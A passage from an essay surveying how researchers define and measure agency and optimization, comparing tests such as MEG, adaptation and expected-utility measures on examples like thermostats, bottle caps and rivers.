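It seems reasonable to call a verdict in the table relative rather than arbitrary if the analyst states the frame, has a reason for it and chooses it before seeing the result. The bottle cap is harder to judge, because nothing about the cap determines whether "open" was one of its options.

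### Whether there is a fact underneath

Filan thinks agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. A reader disagreed, citing bubbles in boiling water, which appear, grow as they rise, split, merge and vanish, much as bacteria grow, divide and die. The reader argued that we don't regard bubbles as agents because we understand the physics and can make more of them at will. If we understood a worm that well, it might stop seeming like an agent.

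Filan replied that even if he could fully understand and reproduce something that runs UCB (upper confidence bound, a method for choosing among options with uncertain rewards), it would still seem to him like an optimization algorithm. UCB gives an option a higher score if it has yielded high rewards or been tried few times, then picks the option with the highest score. Those scores are in the program whether or not anyone understands it. The reply works well for programs like this but helps less with natural selection, where people disagree about whether anything represents a score.

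*A Matter of Time* (2026) looks at how systems maintain themselves to find a fact that doesn't depend on the analyst's choices. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the standards that govern their persistence have different origins. The paper argues that formal descriptions alone can't identify which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints. On this view, the analyst doesn't always get to choose the boundary, because a cell builds its own membrane. A thermostat's case, by contrast, is built by a manufacturer. A river is a less clear case because it carves the channel that guides it.

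Flint wants to ask about the whole system instead of asking which part is the optimizer. He suspects people look for a central part because they picture their own minds as centralized, and he thinks human minds are much less centralized than that. Kenton and colleagues object that his definition does not identify which part is the agent. They doubt retargetability can identify the agent, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome.

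One of Flint's readers noticed that it is easier to redirect an agent by interfering with its sensors than with the parts that carry out its actions. If a thermostat's sensor reads 2 degrees too low, the room settles 2 degrees warmer. If the heater loses a third of its power, the room in the earlier model still reaches 20 °C, because the thermostat runs the heater for longer. This suggests that the decision happens somewhere between the sensor and the heater. Flint's question therefore has a reasonable answer for a thermostat, though he may be right that no part of a tree is the optimizer.

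Orseau and colleagues treat a verdict as the probability an observer assigns to a system being an agent, which depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. Two observers can therefore disagree about a thermostat without either making a mistake. Evidence often reduces such disagreements, because observers who start with different weights soon learn to make similar predictions. But if a goal and a rule always predict the same behavior, as with the rock in the pipe, the observers' initial weights permanently determine the verdict.

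Pluralists hold that several concepts share the word "agent". *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* notes that some definitions equate agency with self-maintenance and that the biologist Michael Levin has argued that even memories can count as agents. The paper uses a stricter concept because that is what quantum theories of mind and free will try to explain.

*Draft*, an unfinished essay about a "toolbox" for optimization, takes a similar approach to measurement. One of its tools measures how far a system has moved up a ranking, then subtracts the average movement across a chosen set of starting states. The essay suggests that such measures let us discuss bottle caps more precisely. A commenter on *Draft* replied that the cap's problem is a lack of robustness, since it stops keeping water in when its surroundings change. A pluralist can accept both points, because the cap does well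 on one measure and badly on the other. Dovetail, by contrast, still hopes to find a formal definition of an optimizing system.

Pluralism fits the comparison of the two thermostats best, since MEG and the adaptation test each give a correct result for the property they measure. Pluralism is also compatible with much of Filan's view, because whether a program searches can be a mechanical fact even if people don't always mean something that searches when they say "agent".

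### Combining the tests

If several properties matter, a test can require all of them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its surroundings, pursue goals by planning several steps, and keep some memory. Thermostats, bottle caps, rivers, evolution and markets all fail because they don't plan, so on these cases the combined test gives the same results as a test for planning alone.

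*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) requires an agent to have choices in three senses, one of which is a choice of goals. A system with a goal must have been able to hold the opposite goal, and some lasting state in it must record which one it holds. A river fails because water can't aim to run uphill. A thermostat's wiring records one of two opposite goals, but somebody else chose that goal.

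*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* also sets three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to keep itself within a safe range of states, remain stable as an object, and have actions that make a difference outside it. A bottle cap with no actions fails the last condition, so the verdict again depends on which actions the cap is listed as having.

A single pass or fail can also hide useful differences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* therefore scores systems on many criteria separately, although it sets a minimum for agents. Its thermostat falls below the minimum but gets partial credit for feedback, because it senses the effect of its own switching. A bottle cap would get no credit for feedback.

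MacDermott and colleagues suggest a narrower combination, calculating MEG in altered surroundings as well as ordinary ones. The signed version then agrees with the adaptation test about the thermostat. But to combine the scores into one number, the analyst must also choose how much weight to give surroundings that may never exist. If the normal heater and the cooling one count equally, the ordinary thermostat's average score is 0. If the cooling heater counts for only 1%, the thermostat's average is 0.68, almost as high as that of a thermostat that adapts.

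Some theories associate agency with a property that MEG can't detect. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* describes agents that try to explore a wide range of actions and states. These agents can perform as well as agents that maximize rewards while behaving more diversely, and the paper suggests that they may have greater agency. If a mouse has four possible moves, two equally good and two bad, it gets a MEG score of 0.69 whether it always makes the same good move or varies between the two.

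The properties people want from a measure can also conflict. After *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed six requirements for a measure of how strongly an action optimizes for a utility function:

- Small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't affect the score.
- Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect it either.
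- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- A gamble between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

They proved that only rescaled versions of expected utility meet all six conditions. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. They also wanted a measure to offer some insight that expected utility doesn't, and these don't seem to. This suggests that researchers will have to give up one of the six conditions, though it isn't strictly a proof of impossibility, because "insight" has no formal definition here.

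Yudkowsky's measure doesn't meet three of the requirements, including the one that higher expected utility should give a higher score. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Guaranteeing the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the best and worst outcomes scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement about gambles. His measure finds the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected utility at least as high. If two outcomes are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the better one to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.3 bits. The score is infinite if the better outcome is guaranteed, so a perfect thermostat and a perfect bottle cap would tie. None of these measures can be used to tell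 whether a system adapts or searches, because they use only the default, the result and the preferences.

Constructing the default can also require knowing where the agent is. Yudkowsky imagined a friend driving him to an airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. To score the friend's driving, he has to compare it with a car that turns at random. According to a passage that a reader quoted in response to the proof, he doesn't really expect random turns, because he knows the friend is heading for the airport. He has to set aside the friend's purpose while keeping everything else he knows, which he can do only if he has already identified the friend as the agent.
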